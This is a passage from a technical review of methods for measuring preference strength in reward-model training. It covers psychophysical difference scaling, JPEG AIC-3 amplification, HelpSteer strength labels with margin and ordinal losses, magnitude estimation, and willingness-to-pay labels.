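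Methods for analyzing triads estimate the relative spacing of items more reliably than the distances between them in just noticeable differences. Men and colleagues simulated 20,000 similarity judgments of 31 images spread over three just noticeable differences. MLDS, stochastic triplet embedding and their own method, which is based on the formula above, all produced values that correlated at 0.99 with the true ones. But with default settings, MLDS estimated the length of the scale as 1.8 just noticeable differences, and stochastic triplet embedding estimated it as 2.2. Only their own method recovered the correct length of 3.0, as expected, because the simulated observers followed its assumptions.

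For outputs, the larger problem is that similarity isn't quality. An embedding of ten answers might arrange them by length or format.

### Making small damage visible

Pairwise choices between nearly identical images are close to guesses, so measuring such small differences takes many choices. Men and colleagues tried to make the differences easier to see in three ways. They doubled the difference in color between each pixel of the damaged image and the same pixel of the original, enlarged part of the image to twice its size, and alternated each damaged image with the original eight times a second, so that the damage appeared as flicker.

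Ten photographs were damaged in seven ways, such as blurring or compression, at 12 levels spaced about a quarter of a just noticeable difference apart. Online workers saw two damaged versions with the original and said which looked more like the original or, in the flicker conditions, which side flickered more. An answer counted as correct if it matched the actual order of damage, and "not sure" counted as half correct.

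| Presentation | Length of scale, in just noticeable differences | Correct | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.1 | 77% | 2.3 seconds |
| Amplified and enlarged | About 4 | 78% | 2.1 seconds |
| Flicker | 5 | 85% | 2.2 seconds |
| All three | Almost 9 | 86% | 2.0 seconds |

The benefit was greatest for slight damage. Workers comparing an original with a copy one level worse were right 52% of the time without aids and 88% of the time with all three. But beyond about 1.25 just noticeable differences, amplifying and enlarging the images made people less sensitive than plain viewing did, partly because pixel values have a maximum, so the program can't always double a large difference.

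A second experiment, which used only motion blur at 30 levels, allowed any version of the image to serve as the middle item, so that people compared neighboring gaps. With all three aids, the scale became about 7.5 times as long as without them, whereas comparisons with the original had lengthened it by a factor of only 1.8 for the same blur. After dividing by 7.5 to make the scales comparable, Men and colleagues found that 300 to 400 aided responses gave confidence intervals as narrow as 10,000 plain ones, so each aided response provided as much precision as 25 to 33 plain ones. This figure applies to one kind of damage and the most effective combination of aids.

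The study's published dataset contains about 1.07 million responses to triplet questions, fewer than the headline figure of over 1.7 million. The headline figure matches the total of 86,090 assignments with 20 questions each, which includes rejected work and a separate experiment with category ratings.

### Back to the original images

An amplified scale describes images that people will not normally see. To convert it to a scale for ordinary images, researchers also collect some comparisons of the same images without amplification and find a curve that relates the two scales. JPEG AIC-3 (ISO, 2026), a standard for measuring slight compression damage, uses this approach. It comes from the committee behind the JPEG image format, and ISO published it in February. The standard covers compression damage but not necessarily other kinds, such as camera faults.

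Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, describe the model. For each photograph and compression method, the perceived damage d falls exponentially as the compressed file keeps more data. The damage seen with amplification is

t = γ₁d + γ₂d²

A single maximum likelihood fit to the plain and amplified responses estimates both curves. For instance, if γ₁ were 2.4 and γ₂ were −0.2, amplification would turn damage of 1 into 2.2 and damage of 2 into 4.0, so an image that measured 2.2 with amplification would get a final value of 1.

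Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, tested the method before it became a standard. They collected about 440,000 responses to 250 compressed images, using all ten levels of compression for the amplified comparisons and every second level for the plain ones. Nearly half of the batches failed a reliability check. In the rest, amplification made the scale about twice as long, so Testolina and colleagues infer that the converted values are about twice as precise. They would have needed roughly four times as many plain comparisons to get the same improvement without amplification. The plain values mostly fell within the confidence intervals of the converted ones.

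Using a separate curve for each combination of photograph and compression method fit the data best, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. Amplification therefore exaggerates some kinds of damage more than others. With separate curves, the conversion can reverse the order of two images made by different compression methods, and only the plain comparisons can show whether the reversal is correct.

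Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, have since prepared 9,618 compressed images for further studies. A planned companion standard, AIC-4, will specify software that predicts such judgments.

AIC-3 measures image damage that people can barely see, in units of how reliably they see it. That is almost the opposite of measuring strong preferences. Choices between language model outputs are often nearly unanimous already, and amplifying the differences would make them even more so.

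### Three outputs to one prompt

Comparing neighboring gaps suits language model outputs better. A rater could read three answers to a prompt, rank them, and then say whether the middle one is closer in quality to the best or to the worst. The ranking supplies the order that MLDS needs for each rater, with no extra reading. If the rater can't rank the three, the researcher can discard that triad. As with quadruples, the question has to mention quality, or raters may judge similarity instead.

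Suppose the best answer to a drug question gives the right dose in clear prose, the middle one gives the right dose in clumsy prose, and the worst gives a dangerous dose. Each pairwise choice among the three is easy, but a rater who puts the middle answer closer to the best has also judged the dangerous dose to be a worse fault than the clumsy prose. A single judgment shows which of the two gaps on either side of the middle answer is larger, but not how many times larger. And since the two gaps share an output, the rater can't compare an improvement to a medical answer with an improvement to a poem.

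### A reference answer is not an original photograph

In studies of compression, the original is by definition the best possible version, so a greater distance from it means more damage. A reference answer to a prompt is rarely the best possible answer. If its quality is 5, outputs with qualities of 3 and 7 are equally far from it, but the second is much better than the first.

Distance can also favor the wrong output. If a reference recommends 5 mg of a drug, a dangerous copy that says 50 mg is much more similar to it than a correct answer in completely different words. Asking which output falls further below the reference in quality would avoid this mistake, but if both outputs are worse than the reference, this amounts to an ordinary choice between them.

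A mediocre reference would be more useful than an excellent one. If one output is better than the reference and the other is worse, asking people which differs from it more in quality makes them compare two neighboring gaps, and their answers carry information about strength of preference.

### Highlighting the differences

Highlighting the passages where two outputs differ might be the nearest equivalent of amplification for text. It would work more like flicker, since it shows readers where the differences are without making them larger. A rater who would have missed the extra zero in "50 mg" will see it, which should make the judgments less noisy.

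But highlighting gives a misspelt word the same prominence as a wrong dose, so raters may judge how much text is highlighted instead of how much the changes matter. Highlighting also helps little when two answers were written independently, because almost every sentence differs.

Real amplification would have to make the same flaw bigger. Doubling the color difference in a damaged image usually makes the same damage worse. Adding a second misspelt word to a text might be comparable, but doubling a wrong dose can turn a harmless error into a fatal one, and a second false claim is a new error with its own importance.

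Researchers could test highlighting the way the JPEG committee tests amplification, by collecting some judgments without it and looking for a curve that relates the scales obtained with and without it. If highlighting makes spelling mistakes seem worse than dosage errors, and raters without highlighting judge the reverse, no steadily rising curve can convert one scale into the other.

Even then, the unaided judgments might not be the right standard. AIC-3 is meant to describe how images look to ordinary viewers, so judgments from plain viewing take precedence in any disagreement. With text, raters may consider a dangerous answer harmless only because they overlooked the dose. A developer would first have to decide whether the scale should reflect what readers notice on their own or what they would think after someone pointed out the error.

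## Graded comparisons: which output is better, and by how much

In a graded comparison, a rater reads two outputs, picks the better one, and says how much better it is, using ordered categories such as "slightly better" and "much better". This takes fewer outputs than quadruple and triad judgments, which compare two gaps and so need at least three. Many developers already collect graded comparisons. Psychologists analyze them with ordinal difference scaling, a model that assumes only the order of the categories and estimates how large a gap each one covers.

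### Categories with unknown boundaries

The model has two equations, which Reisenzein and Junge present as a small theory of how people make the judgment. First, the rater forms an impression of the gap between items a and b:

Δ = Ψb − Ψa + ε

The error ε is normal with standard deviation σ, as in MLDS. The rater then gives answer j if the impression lies between two boundaries:

R = j if θⱼ₋₁ < Δ ≤ θⱼ

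The first category has no lower limit and the last has no upper limit. Statisticians call this an ordered probit model.

Suppose a rater has three categories for each output. On b's side, "slightly better" covers impressions from 0 to 1, "better" from 1 to 2.5, and "much better" everything above 2.5. The noise σ is 1, and the true difference is 1.5 in b's favor.

| Answer | Impression Δ | Probability |
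|---|---|---|
| a is better, by any amount | Below 0 | 7% |
| b is slightly better | 0 to 1 | 24% |
| b is better | 1 to 2.5 | 53% |
| b is much better | Above 2.5 | 16% |

The third probability, for example, is Φ(2.5 − 1.5) − Φ(1 − 1.5) = 0.84 − 0.31 = 0.53.

Suppose we know the boundaries but not the gap, and the rater answers "better" once. The gap that makes this answer most probable is 1.75, halfway between the two boundaries. If the rater had only chosen b, without saying how much better it was, the best-fitting gap would be infinite. It would also be infinite if the rater had answered "much better", because that answer keeps getting more probable as the gap grows.

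We don't know the boundaries either, so we have to estimate them from how the gaps add up. Suppose a rater calls b slightly better than a, c slightly better than b, and c much better than a. Without noise, "much better" must start at less than twice the largest gap that still counts as "slightly better". Each set of comparisons like this narrows the range of possible boundaries.

With ten items and 12 categories, the model has 20 unknowns, namely nine scale values and 11 boundaries. Ten items form 45 pairs, so judging each pair once gives 45 answers for estimating the unknowns. Some versions assume that the boundaries on the two sides mirror each other, which reduces the number of unknown boundaries from 11 to six.

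### Disgust and relief

Junge and Reisenzein (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling versus Ordinal Difference Scaling of emotion intensity*, tested the method on two emotions. In the first experiment, ten people rated ten pictures of disgusting things, such as maggots and moldy bread, from 0 to 10. They also made all 45 graded comparisons in 12 categories and judged all 990 possible quadruples, then repeated everything three days later. In the second, ten people judged how relieved they would feel in 12 situations, such as finally finding an apartment, each described in a sentence or two. They made 66 graded comparisons and 495 quadruple judgments per session.

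The table shows how well each person's results from the two sessions correlated, on average.

| Material | Ratings | Graded comparisons | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgusting pictures | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Descriptions of relief | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

All three methods were less reliable for the written descriptions than for the pictures. Language model outputs are much longer than these descriptions, so raters may judge them even less consistently.

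Across their published studies, Reisenzein and Junge report an average reliability of 0.95 for difference scales and 0.79 for ratings. Part of the advantage comes from the number of judgments, since in the picture experiment each rating scale used ten and each graded scale used 45. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, five independent ratings per picture (50 judgments) would also raise reliability from 0.79 to 0.95. A single graded comparison therefore seems to be about as informative as a single rating. The 0.95 average also includes some reliabilities estimated by bootstrap instead of from a second session, which may inflate it.

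Five independent ratings are hard to get, though, because people remember the number they gave a picture and repeat it. Comparing the picture with a different one each time makes them judge it afresh. This should apply to language model outputs too, since a rater who has given an essay a 7 will probably remember it.

Junge and Reisenzein also converted the graded answers into quadruple judgments. If a person finds one picture "much more" disgusting than another, and a third only "a little more" disgusting than a fourth, the first difference must be larger. Fitting MLDS to these derived judgments gave almost the same scales as ordinal difference scaling, with average correlations of 0.99 for disgust and 0.98 for relief. This shows that the choice of model hardly matters, although both models were fitted to the same answers.

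When people judged quadruples directly, the two methods agreed less well, with average correlations between 0.70 and 0.82 in the four sets of sessions. One person's two quadruple scales for disgust correlated with each other at 0.96, but at only about −0.2 with the graded scales and −0.4 with the ratings. This person was apparently judging something other than the difference in disgust, though very consistently. Junge and Reisenzein found that graded scales agreed better with people's ratings on average than quadruple scales did. That may be partly because everyone had to make hundreds of quadruple judgments after finishing the ratings and graded comparisons.

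Graded comparisons would require much less reading. Reading 45 pairs of 200-word outputs takes about an hour and a quarter, while reading 210 quadruples at the same speed takes nearly 12 hours. The researcher also doesn't need to know the order of the outputs in advance, because each answer includes a choice of the better output.

### Strength labels in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

The strength labels in preference datasets come from graded comparisons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA collected 40,476 labeled pairs of outputs. Raters chose one of six answers, from −3 (the first output is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with "better" and "slightly better" in between. They could not call the outputs equal but could declare both invalid. They also explained each choice in a sentence or two.

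Three to five people judged each pair, and the developers then combined their answers:

- They dropped any pair that at least one rater had declared invalid.
- They kept the three labels closest to each other.
- They dropped the pair if those three labels still differed by more than 2.
- They averaged the three labels and rounded the result to a whole number.

A label of 0 in HelpSteer3 means that raters were split between two slight preferences, not that they found the outputs equal. Raters could not answer 0 themselves. The published label is the rounded average of three ratings that differ by at most 2, so raters can disagree about which output is better only if some answer −1 and others answer 1. The average is then a third of a point from zero and rounds to 0. If all three raters prefer the same output, the average is at least 1 point from zero.

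The earlier HelpSteer2 dataset has 9,125 pairs labeled on the same scale from −3 to 3. Its label distribution peaks near 0, while most of HelpSteer3 has peaks near −2 and 2.

### Fixed margins

Developers first used strength labels in training by adding fixed numbers to the Bradley–Terry formula. Let s be the reward model's score for the chosen output minus its score for the rejected one. Ordinary training minimizes the loss −log σ(s), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the probability of the rater's choice under Bradley–Terry. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, subtracted a margin m that depended on the label:

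−log σ(s − m)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites one set of margins that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the chosen output scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss without a margin is 0.13, so training does little more to separate the pair. With a margin of 3, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores apart about six times as hard.

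*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) introduced another loss, which multiplies the ordinary one by the strength k of the label, from 1 to 3:

−k log σ(s)

A pair labeled "much better" then counts as much as three pairs labeled "slightly better". According to Wang and colleagues, this scaled loss worked better than either the ordinary loss or a margin, and they used it to train their reward models on HelpSteer3. But weighting pairs this way doesn't measure how much better one output is than another. If raters labeled every pair "much better" instead of "slightly better", all the weights would triple and the best-fitting scores would stay the same.

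Neither loss penalizes a gap for being too large. If a rater calls an output slightly better and the reward model already scores it 5 points higher, both losses still push the scores further apart, though less strongly than for a pair labeled "much better".

Both also assume equal steps between categories. The emotion studies offer some support for this. Reisenzein and Junge fitted a version of difference scaling that treats the categories as evenly spaced numbers, and its scales correlated above 0.99 with those from ordinal difference scaling. In one of their earlier experiments, a theory of relief and disappointment fitted the evenly spaced scales better than it fitted MLDS scales. But each of those scale values combines many comparisons in 12 categories, so errors in the spacing can partly cancel. In preference datasets, most outputs appear in only one comparison, with three categories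 on each side, so these errors can't cancel.

### Boundaries learned from the data

Afsharrad and colleagues replace the fixed numbers with boundaries that the reward model learns during training. Let s now be the first output's score minus the second's, and let the label's category lie between the boundaries θ_low and θ_high. The loss is

−log [σ(θ_high − s) − σ(θ_low − s)]

This is ordinal difference scaling, except that the noise follows a logistic distribution, as in Bradley–Terry, and a reward model computes the scale values from the text. If a rater calls one output "slightly better", a label that covers score differences from 0 to 1, but the model scores it 5 points higher than the other, this loss pulls the two scores closer together.

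The unit of the scores still has to be set. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training pair in the right category, it can keep reducing the loss by stretching the scores and the category boundaries together. They prevent this by penalizing large boundaries, so the size of the scores depends partly on how strong the penalty is.

They trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each HelpSteer dataset and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Both benchmarks check whether a reward model gives the better of two outputs a higher score. The version with mirrored boundaries had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Methods with fixed numbers had the best average in four, and another ordinal loss did in one.

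In one comparison, the ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley–Terry training. This is fairly good evidence that the labels contain useful information. The average size of an error also fell by 87%, from 3.8 points to 0.5, but this is harder to interpret because the penalty on the boundaries keeps all the scores small. That would shrink the errors even if they were just as large relative to the model's other scores.

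The model was less successful at predicting the labels. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one step 73% of the time. The best results from models trained with fixed numbers, with boundaries added afterward, were 16% and 49%. But about 22% of HelpSteer2 training pairs are ties, so always predicting a tie would probably have beaten those models at exact prediction. Coming within one step is also easy for a model that can predict only which output is better, because always predicting 2 in that direction is within one step of 1, 2 and 3.

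In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved training labels one step up or down, in up to 100% of pairs. These shifts could turn a slight preference into a tie but never reversed one. The average score on RewardBench stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. A reward model can evidently rank outputs well even when the strengths in its training labels are off by a step, so a good benchmark score is not evidence that the boundaries between preference strengths are in the right place.

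Unlike the emotion studies, preference datasets contain almost no loops of comparisons, so the model can't learn the boundaries between labels from how gaps add up. It instead estimates them from how often raters give each label to pairs it treats as similar. Suppose the 760 choices of the friendlier output in the thousand pairs consist of 360 labels of "slightly better", 250 of "better" and 150 of "much better". With logistic noise, the gap is 1.15, "better" starts at 1.56 and "much better" starts at 2.89. All three numbers are in units of noise and depend on its assumed shape, as an ordinary Bradley–Terry score does.

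### A noise scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues go back to fixed margins but let the noise differ between prompts. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on chosen and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. An output's score is based on how much more probable it has become under the model being trained than under a fixed reference model. With s as the difference between the chosen and rejected scores, their main loss is

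−log σ((s − τk)/q)

where k is the strength label from 1 to 3, τ sets the size of the steps, and q is the noise scale for the prompt. Suppose τ is 1, the label is 3 and the chosen output is ahead by 2, so it falls short of its margin by 1. Training pushes the scores apart less than half as hard if q is 2 as it does if q is 1.

To learn q, Khorasani and colleagues split the prompts into five groups and trained five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups. They then compared each model's scores on the remaining group with the margins, and trained a small network to predict the best-fitting value of q from a prompt. The final version also divides each output's score by its length, because longer outputs otherwise tend to have larger scores.

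An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on HelpSteer3 in several ways, and an existing reward model compared each version's outputs with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons that each version won on two sets of prompts.

| Training | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins only | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| With learned noise scale | 59.4% | 55.8% |
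| With length correction | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| With both | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The learned noise scale added about one percentage point by itself, but six to nine points when combined with the length correction. Each figure comes from a single training run.

This training result doesn't show that q measures the noise in raters' judgments, because q may reflect any kind of error in the auxiliary models, as Khorasani and colleagues point out. They also prove that known margins can separate a prompt's noise from its gaps only if the margins conflict in a certain way. For example, the labels may put every pair among three outputs one step apart, even though two single steps should add up to a double one. Only 12 prompts in HelpSteer3 and none in HelpSteer2 meet this condition. The method also limits q to between 0.5 and 2, so it can represent at most a fourfold difference in noise between prompts.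 In the earlier example of a medical and a style prompt with identical choice rates, the noise differed by a factor of 500.

Khorasani and colleagues also tried a second loss, −log σ(s/q − τk). In the main loss, "much better" stands for a certain amount of value, but in the second it stands for a certain number of units of noise, so a noisier prompt needs a larger gap to earn the same label. If the second interpretation is right, strength labels have the same ambiguity as choice rates. The experiments don't settle which interpretation is right. Without the length correction, the main loss did better with the 8-billion-parameter model, but on the 800 prompts the second did slightly better with a smaller model, and the confidence intervals overlap.

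### Do strong labels predict agreement?

Khorasani and colleagues withheld one HelpSteer3 rater's judgment at a time to test whether the labels of preference strength carry information. When the other raters were unanimous, the withheld judgment matched their choice 96.4% of the time if their labels were weak and 100% of the time if they were strong. The difference of 3.6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 4.3. In a larger part of the dataset, the difference was 4.2 points.

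The labels seem to add information to a plain choice, because another rater is more likely to disagree with a slight preference than with a strong one. But the result doesn't support treating the labels as equally spaced. Agreement was already 100% for labels of middling strength, so it would be the same whether "much better" meant a gap twice as large as "better" or 200 times as large. Khorasani and colleagues add that the check can't distinguish a large gap from a small gap with little noise.

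Even the evidence that the labels carry information is weaker than it seems, because the dataset's filter could have produced the pattern by itself. If two raters answer 1 and 2 and a third answers −1, the filter removes the pair because −1 is three steps from 2. A pair with a dissenting third rater can stay in the dataset only if the other two both reported a slight preference. The two stronger groups would therefore show 100% agreement even if raters had chosen their labels at random. The audit's numbers fit this explanation. About 118 withheld judgments disagreed, all in the weak group. If the other 2,349 pairs had three unanimous judgments each, they would supply 7,047 withheld judgments, bringing the total to the audit's 7,165.

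A fairer test would use all three to five original judgments, including those the filter removed. Until someone runs it, the lower error count on RewardBench is better evidence that the labels are informative.

### Boundaries that differ between raters and prompts

Ordinal difference scaling fits each person's judgments separately, so it doesn't matter if two people mean different things by "much better". Training a reward model on pooled labels requires assuming that they mean the same thing. That seems unlikely, because people who preferred a £16 lottery to a £15 one rated it anywhere from "slightly better" to "very much better".

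HelpSteer3 may show the same problem on a larger scale. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and coding prompts, and their labels cluster near −2 and 2. A company called Translated supplied the raters for prompts in languages other than English, and their labels cluster near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the outputs really were closer in quality. In training, the first explanation calls for different boundaries and the second for smaller gaps. We can't tell these explanations apart from the labels alone, because different people judged the different kinds of prompts.

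Reisenzein and Junge say there is no fully satisfactory way to put different people's scales in the same unit. One practical approach is to include an item that nearly everyone finds extreme. For model outputs, every rater could judge the same few pairs, such as one output that gives a correct drug dose and another that gives a lethal one.

Boundaries may also shift from prompt to prompt for the same rater. Reisenzein and Junge sketch a theory in which people judge a difference by comparing it with remembered examples of small and large differences, which are more or less specific to the emotion being judged. If raters do this with text, they may judge two poems against other poems and two medical answers against other medical answers. "Much better" would then mean a large difference for poems in one case and for medical answers in the other, so adding the labels together would make no sense.

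Fixed boundaries let us use labels to separate the gap from the noise, much as a fixed threshold for ties would. In the first example of this section, the gap was 1.5 and the noise was 1. The table shows what happens on a second prompt where both are twice as large.

| Answer | First prompt | Second prompt, same boundaries | Second prompt, boundaries doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is better | 7% | 7% | 7% |
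| b is slightly better | 24% | 9% | 24% |
| b is better | 53% | 24% | 53% |
| b is much better | 16% | 60% | 16% |

The labels reveal that the second gap is larger only if the boundaries stay put.

### The top category has no upper limit

Even a rater whose category boundaries never shift can't report how large a difference is once it falls in the top category. In the three-prompt example, a rater would probably label model A's win on the medical question "much better" and model B's two wins on style "slightly better". Counting the labels as 3, 1 and 1 puts A ahead by 3 to 2, which is correct. But if B had four small wins instead of two, B would lead by 4 to 3, although A would still be ahead by 100 − 0.8 = 99.2 in actual value.

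Adding categories above "much better" doesn't solve the problem, because the highest category still has no upper limit. An ordinal model can estimate where that category begins, but a gap just above the boundary still gets the same label as one a hundred times larger.

When a prompt has only two outputs, a label of "much better" sets a lower limit on the gap between them but doesn't measure it. Intermediate outputs can help if raters compare them with each other. In the emotion studies, a picture rated extremely more disgusting than another was usually closer to several pictures in between, and the sum of the smaller gaps gave the size of the large one. If "much better" started at ten times the style gap, raters would need at least 49 intermediate answers to measure a medical gap 500 times as large as the style gap.

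## Numbers, prices and response times as measures of strength

Graded comparisons have a top category, but numbers have no upper limit, so researchers have also asked people to state directly how strong their preferences are, as numbers or sums of money. Other researchers try to infer strength from how quickly people choose or how widely they agree.

### Magnitude estimation

Stevens, who classified the types of scale, also popularized magnitude estimation. The experimenter shows an observer a light, calls its brightness 10, and asks for numbers in proportion for other lights. A light that looks twice as bright should get 20, and one that looks half as bright should get 5. Aguilar and colleagues note that three to five answers per light are usually enough, because noise matters less when the lights are easy to see. Difference scaling, by contrast, typically takes about 210 judgments for ten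 stimuli.

Stevens believed that the answers form a ratio scale. They do only if the numbers people report are proportional to what they perceive, which nobody can check directly. Magnitude estimation can also fail to distinguish the observers with square-root and square scales whom Fechner's method couldn't tell apart. A light four times as strong looks twice as bright to the first observer, who reports a doubled number, and sixteen times as bright to the second. If the second observer reports the fourth root of each perceived brightness, that number doubles too, and the two observers give identical answers for every light. Aguilar and colleagues use a similar pair to explain why magnitude estimation can't recover Ψ without an assumption about how people use numbers.

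Raters of outputs may compress their numbers in the same way. If the medical gap is 500 times the style gap and a rater reports the fourth root of each, the medical gap's number is only 4.7 times the style gap's. Model B would then overtake model A with five small wins, when it should need more than 500.

Compression preserves the order of the gaps when raters give numbers to the gaps themselves, but it can change that order when they give numbers to single outputs. For example, outputs with qualities of 1, 4 and 9 have gaps of 3 and 5, but a rater who reports square roots will rate them 1, 2 and 3, which makes the gaps look equal. Asking how many times better one output is than another also presupposes a true zero, which is hard to define for outputs.

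### Numbers for generated text

*RankME* (2018) tested magnitude estimation on machine-written text. Workers judged 100 short texts from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences. They used a six-point scale, magnitude estimation against a reference sentence, or a new version of magnitude estimation, also called RankME, in which they scored the systems' texts relative to one another. The table shows how well workers agreed when they judged each quality in a separate task, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

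| Method | Naturalness | Overall quality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Magnitude estimation | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| RankME | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Workers who all compress large differences in the same way will agree perfectly, so their agreement is not evidence that the numbers have the right spacing. The spacing also made no difference to the study's ranking of the systems, since TrueSkill, an algorithm that uses only whether each text won, lost or tied, produced the same order. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) describes a larger use of RankME, with 4,239 five-way comparisons for naturalness and 2,979 for quality. The organizers computed the final results with TrueSkill, so only the order of the workers' magnitudes affected them.

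Letting raters give any number avoids the rounding that short scales require. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, prove that rounding can reverse a preference between two systems. Suppose a rater rounds every quality up to a whole number. One system's outputs have qualities of 1.9 and 1.9, which become 2 and 2. The other's have qualities of 1.1 and 2.1, which become 2 and 3. The second system then has the higher average rating, 2.5 against 2, although its true average quality is lower, 1.6 against 1.9.

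But scores are harder to analyze when people choose the numbers freely. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), a thesis on judging search results, gives three drawbacks of magnitude estimation. People find an unbounded scale unnatural, each person uses a different internal scale, and the scores have a long tail of very large numbers. Analysts often take logarithms to deal with the tail, but this can change which system ranks higher. If one system's outputs score 10 and 1,000 and another's score 150 and 150, the first has the higher average score but the second has the higher average logarithm.

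### The same text, a different number

Stevens also claimed that magnitude estimation is immune to context effects, which are changes in people's judgments caused by the instructions or the other stimuli. Reisenzein and Junge call both this claim and the claim of a ratio scale highly questionable. The range of stimuli can cause such an effect. A rater who has seen only good answers may use most of the available numbers to separate clear prose from clumsy prose. After reading a few dangerous answers, the same rater may give clear and clumsy prose nearly the same score, so the measured gap in style would depend on the other answers in the batch.

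The *RankME* experiment shows that instructions can affect scores. When workers scored a text's naturalness, quality and informativeness in one task, their naturalness and quality scores correlated at 0.54 on the six-point scale and 0.44 with magnitude estimation. When they scored each criterion in a separate task, the correlations were about zero. Both setups used the same texts, but the separate naturalness task also hid the data that the text was supposed to describe, which may explain part of the change.

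Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, had workers score chatbot replies in 50 conversations against a human reply. The human reply always counted as 100 in one condition, while in another a formula gave each human reply its own number. Agreement was lower with the varying number, at 0.83 against 0.95 for readability and 0.81 against 0.92 for coherence. However, the 0.95 was the only figure that didn't reach statistical significance, which is odd for such a high value from 40 workers.

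The correlation between readability and coherence scores was 0.79 when workers were given a fixed number and 0.77 when the number varied, but only 0.1 when they used a six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, a tendency to stay close to a number one has been given. But the workers also saw the same human reply for both questions, which could have linked the scores even without a number.

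### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to get the better of two outputs instead of the worse one, an amount economists call willingness to pay. The instructions defined it as the highest acceptable price, above which the rater would rather keep the money and take the worse output. Because a price describes a trade, it has a meaning that "twice as good" lacks. Prices could also put gaps on different prompts, such as requests for poems and questions about drug doses, in the same unit. This requires that an extra dollar be worth the same to the rater however many dollars are at stake, which becomes doubtful when an answer could save a life.

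The raters gave over 25,000 judgments and said that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. In one pair with a high price, 6.34, the outputs were a full answer about data structures and a spreadsheet error code. In a pair with a low price, 0.13, both outputs explained the term "nuclear family" accurately. The order of the two prices makes sense, but we can't tell whether the first preference is 49 times as strong as the second.

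Raters didn't have to pay the prices they gave, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which people gave fairly similar answers whether or not they had to pay. If raters doubled every price, the exaggeration would be harmless because the ratios between gaps would stay the same, but it would matter if they exaggerated some kinds of improvement more than others. For example, the price of a correct dose in a stranger's conversation depends on whether the rater imagines being the patient.

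The dataset also mixes prices with magnitude estimates, in which raters stated the value of an improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Raters earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to guess what others would say instead of reporting their own price. Agreement was about 67% on a small set of shared items.

### Three prompts again

The best test of the prices resembles the three-prompt example. Raters compared two models that differed on only three prompts. They gave a choice and a price for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum trained a blend of the two models and counted a success if the preferred model received more than half the weight. For training on prices, they minimized

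(s − w)²

where w is the price and s is the difference between the two outputs' scores. This penalizes a gap for being too large as well as too small. With only one weight to adjust, training on choices favors whichever model wins at least two prompts, and training on prices favors whichever has the larger total.

Prices identified the model the rater preferred overall in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Prices were right in 44 of these and choices in 16. The counts overlap because both methods count as right when the rater has no overall preference, which must have happened in 12 of the 48 cases. Only prices were right in 32 cases, and only choices were right in four.

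This is fairly good evidence that people's stated gaps can be added across prompts, which choices can't show. But the raters had just stated the prices, so some may have added them up to answer the last question. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results, which makes a favorable outcome more likely. The test is also a lenient check on the size of the gaps, because the prices only have to show whether one win outweighs two others. A rater who reported the square roots of 100, 0.2 and 0.2 would still favor the right model, by 10 to 0.9.

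Ordinary training on the real prices gave less clear results. On new pairs, a model trained on prices scored the rater's preferred output higher 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for one trained on choices, and both figures are close to guessing. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by its price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. They take this as a sign that training on prices gives priority to important cases, but they report no significance test.

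### Two arguments against Bradley–Terry

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley–Terry model. They say the model implies a logistic distribution of prices, whereas the actual prices had a sharper peak and thinner tails. But the logistic distribution in Bradley–Terry describes the noise in repeated judgments of one pair. The spread of prices across pairs depends mainly on which outputs are in the dataset. If every pair had a gap of exactly 1, the average price would be the same for every pair, and raters could still follow Bradley–Terry by choosing the better output 73% of the time.

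For their other argument, they trained one model on prices and another on choices, used both to predict prices for new pairs, and found that the first model's average squared error was 55.92% lower. They conclude that prices contain information that Bradley–Terry can't recover from choices.

The conclusion may well be true, but the size of the error also depends on units, and scores learned from choices are in units of noise. If the prices of three improvements are 1, 2 and 3 and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the squared errors add up to 14 even though every ratio is right. For training, Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the prices to have the same standard deviation as Bradley–Terry scores. They don't say whether they also matched the units of the two models' predictions before comparing errors.

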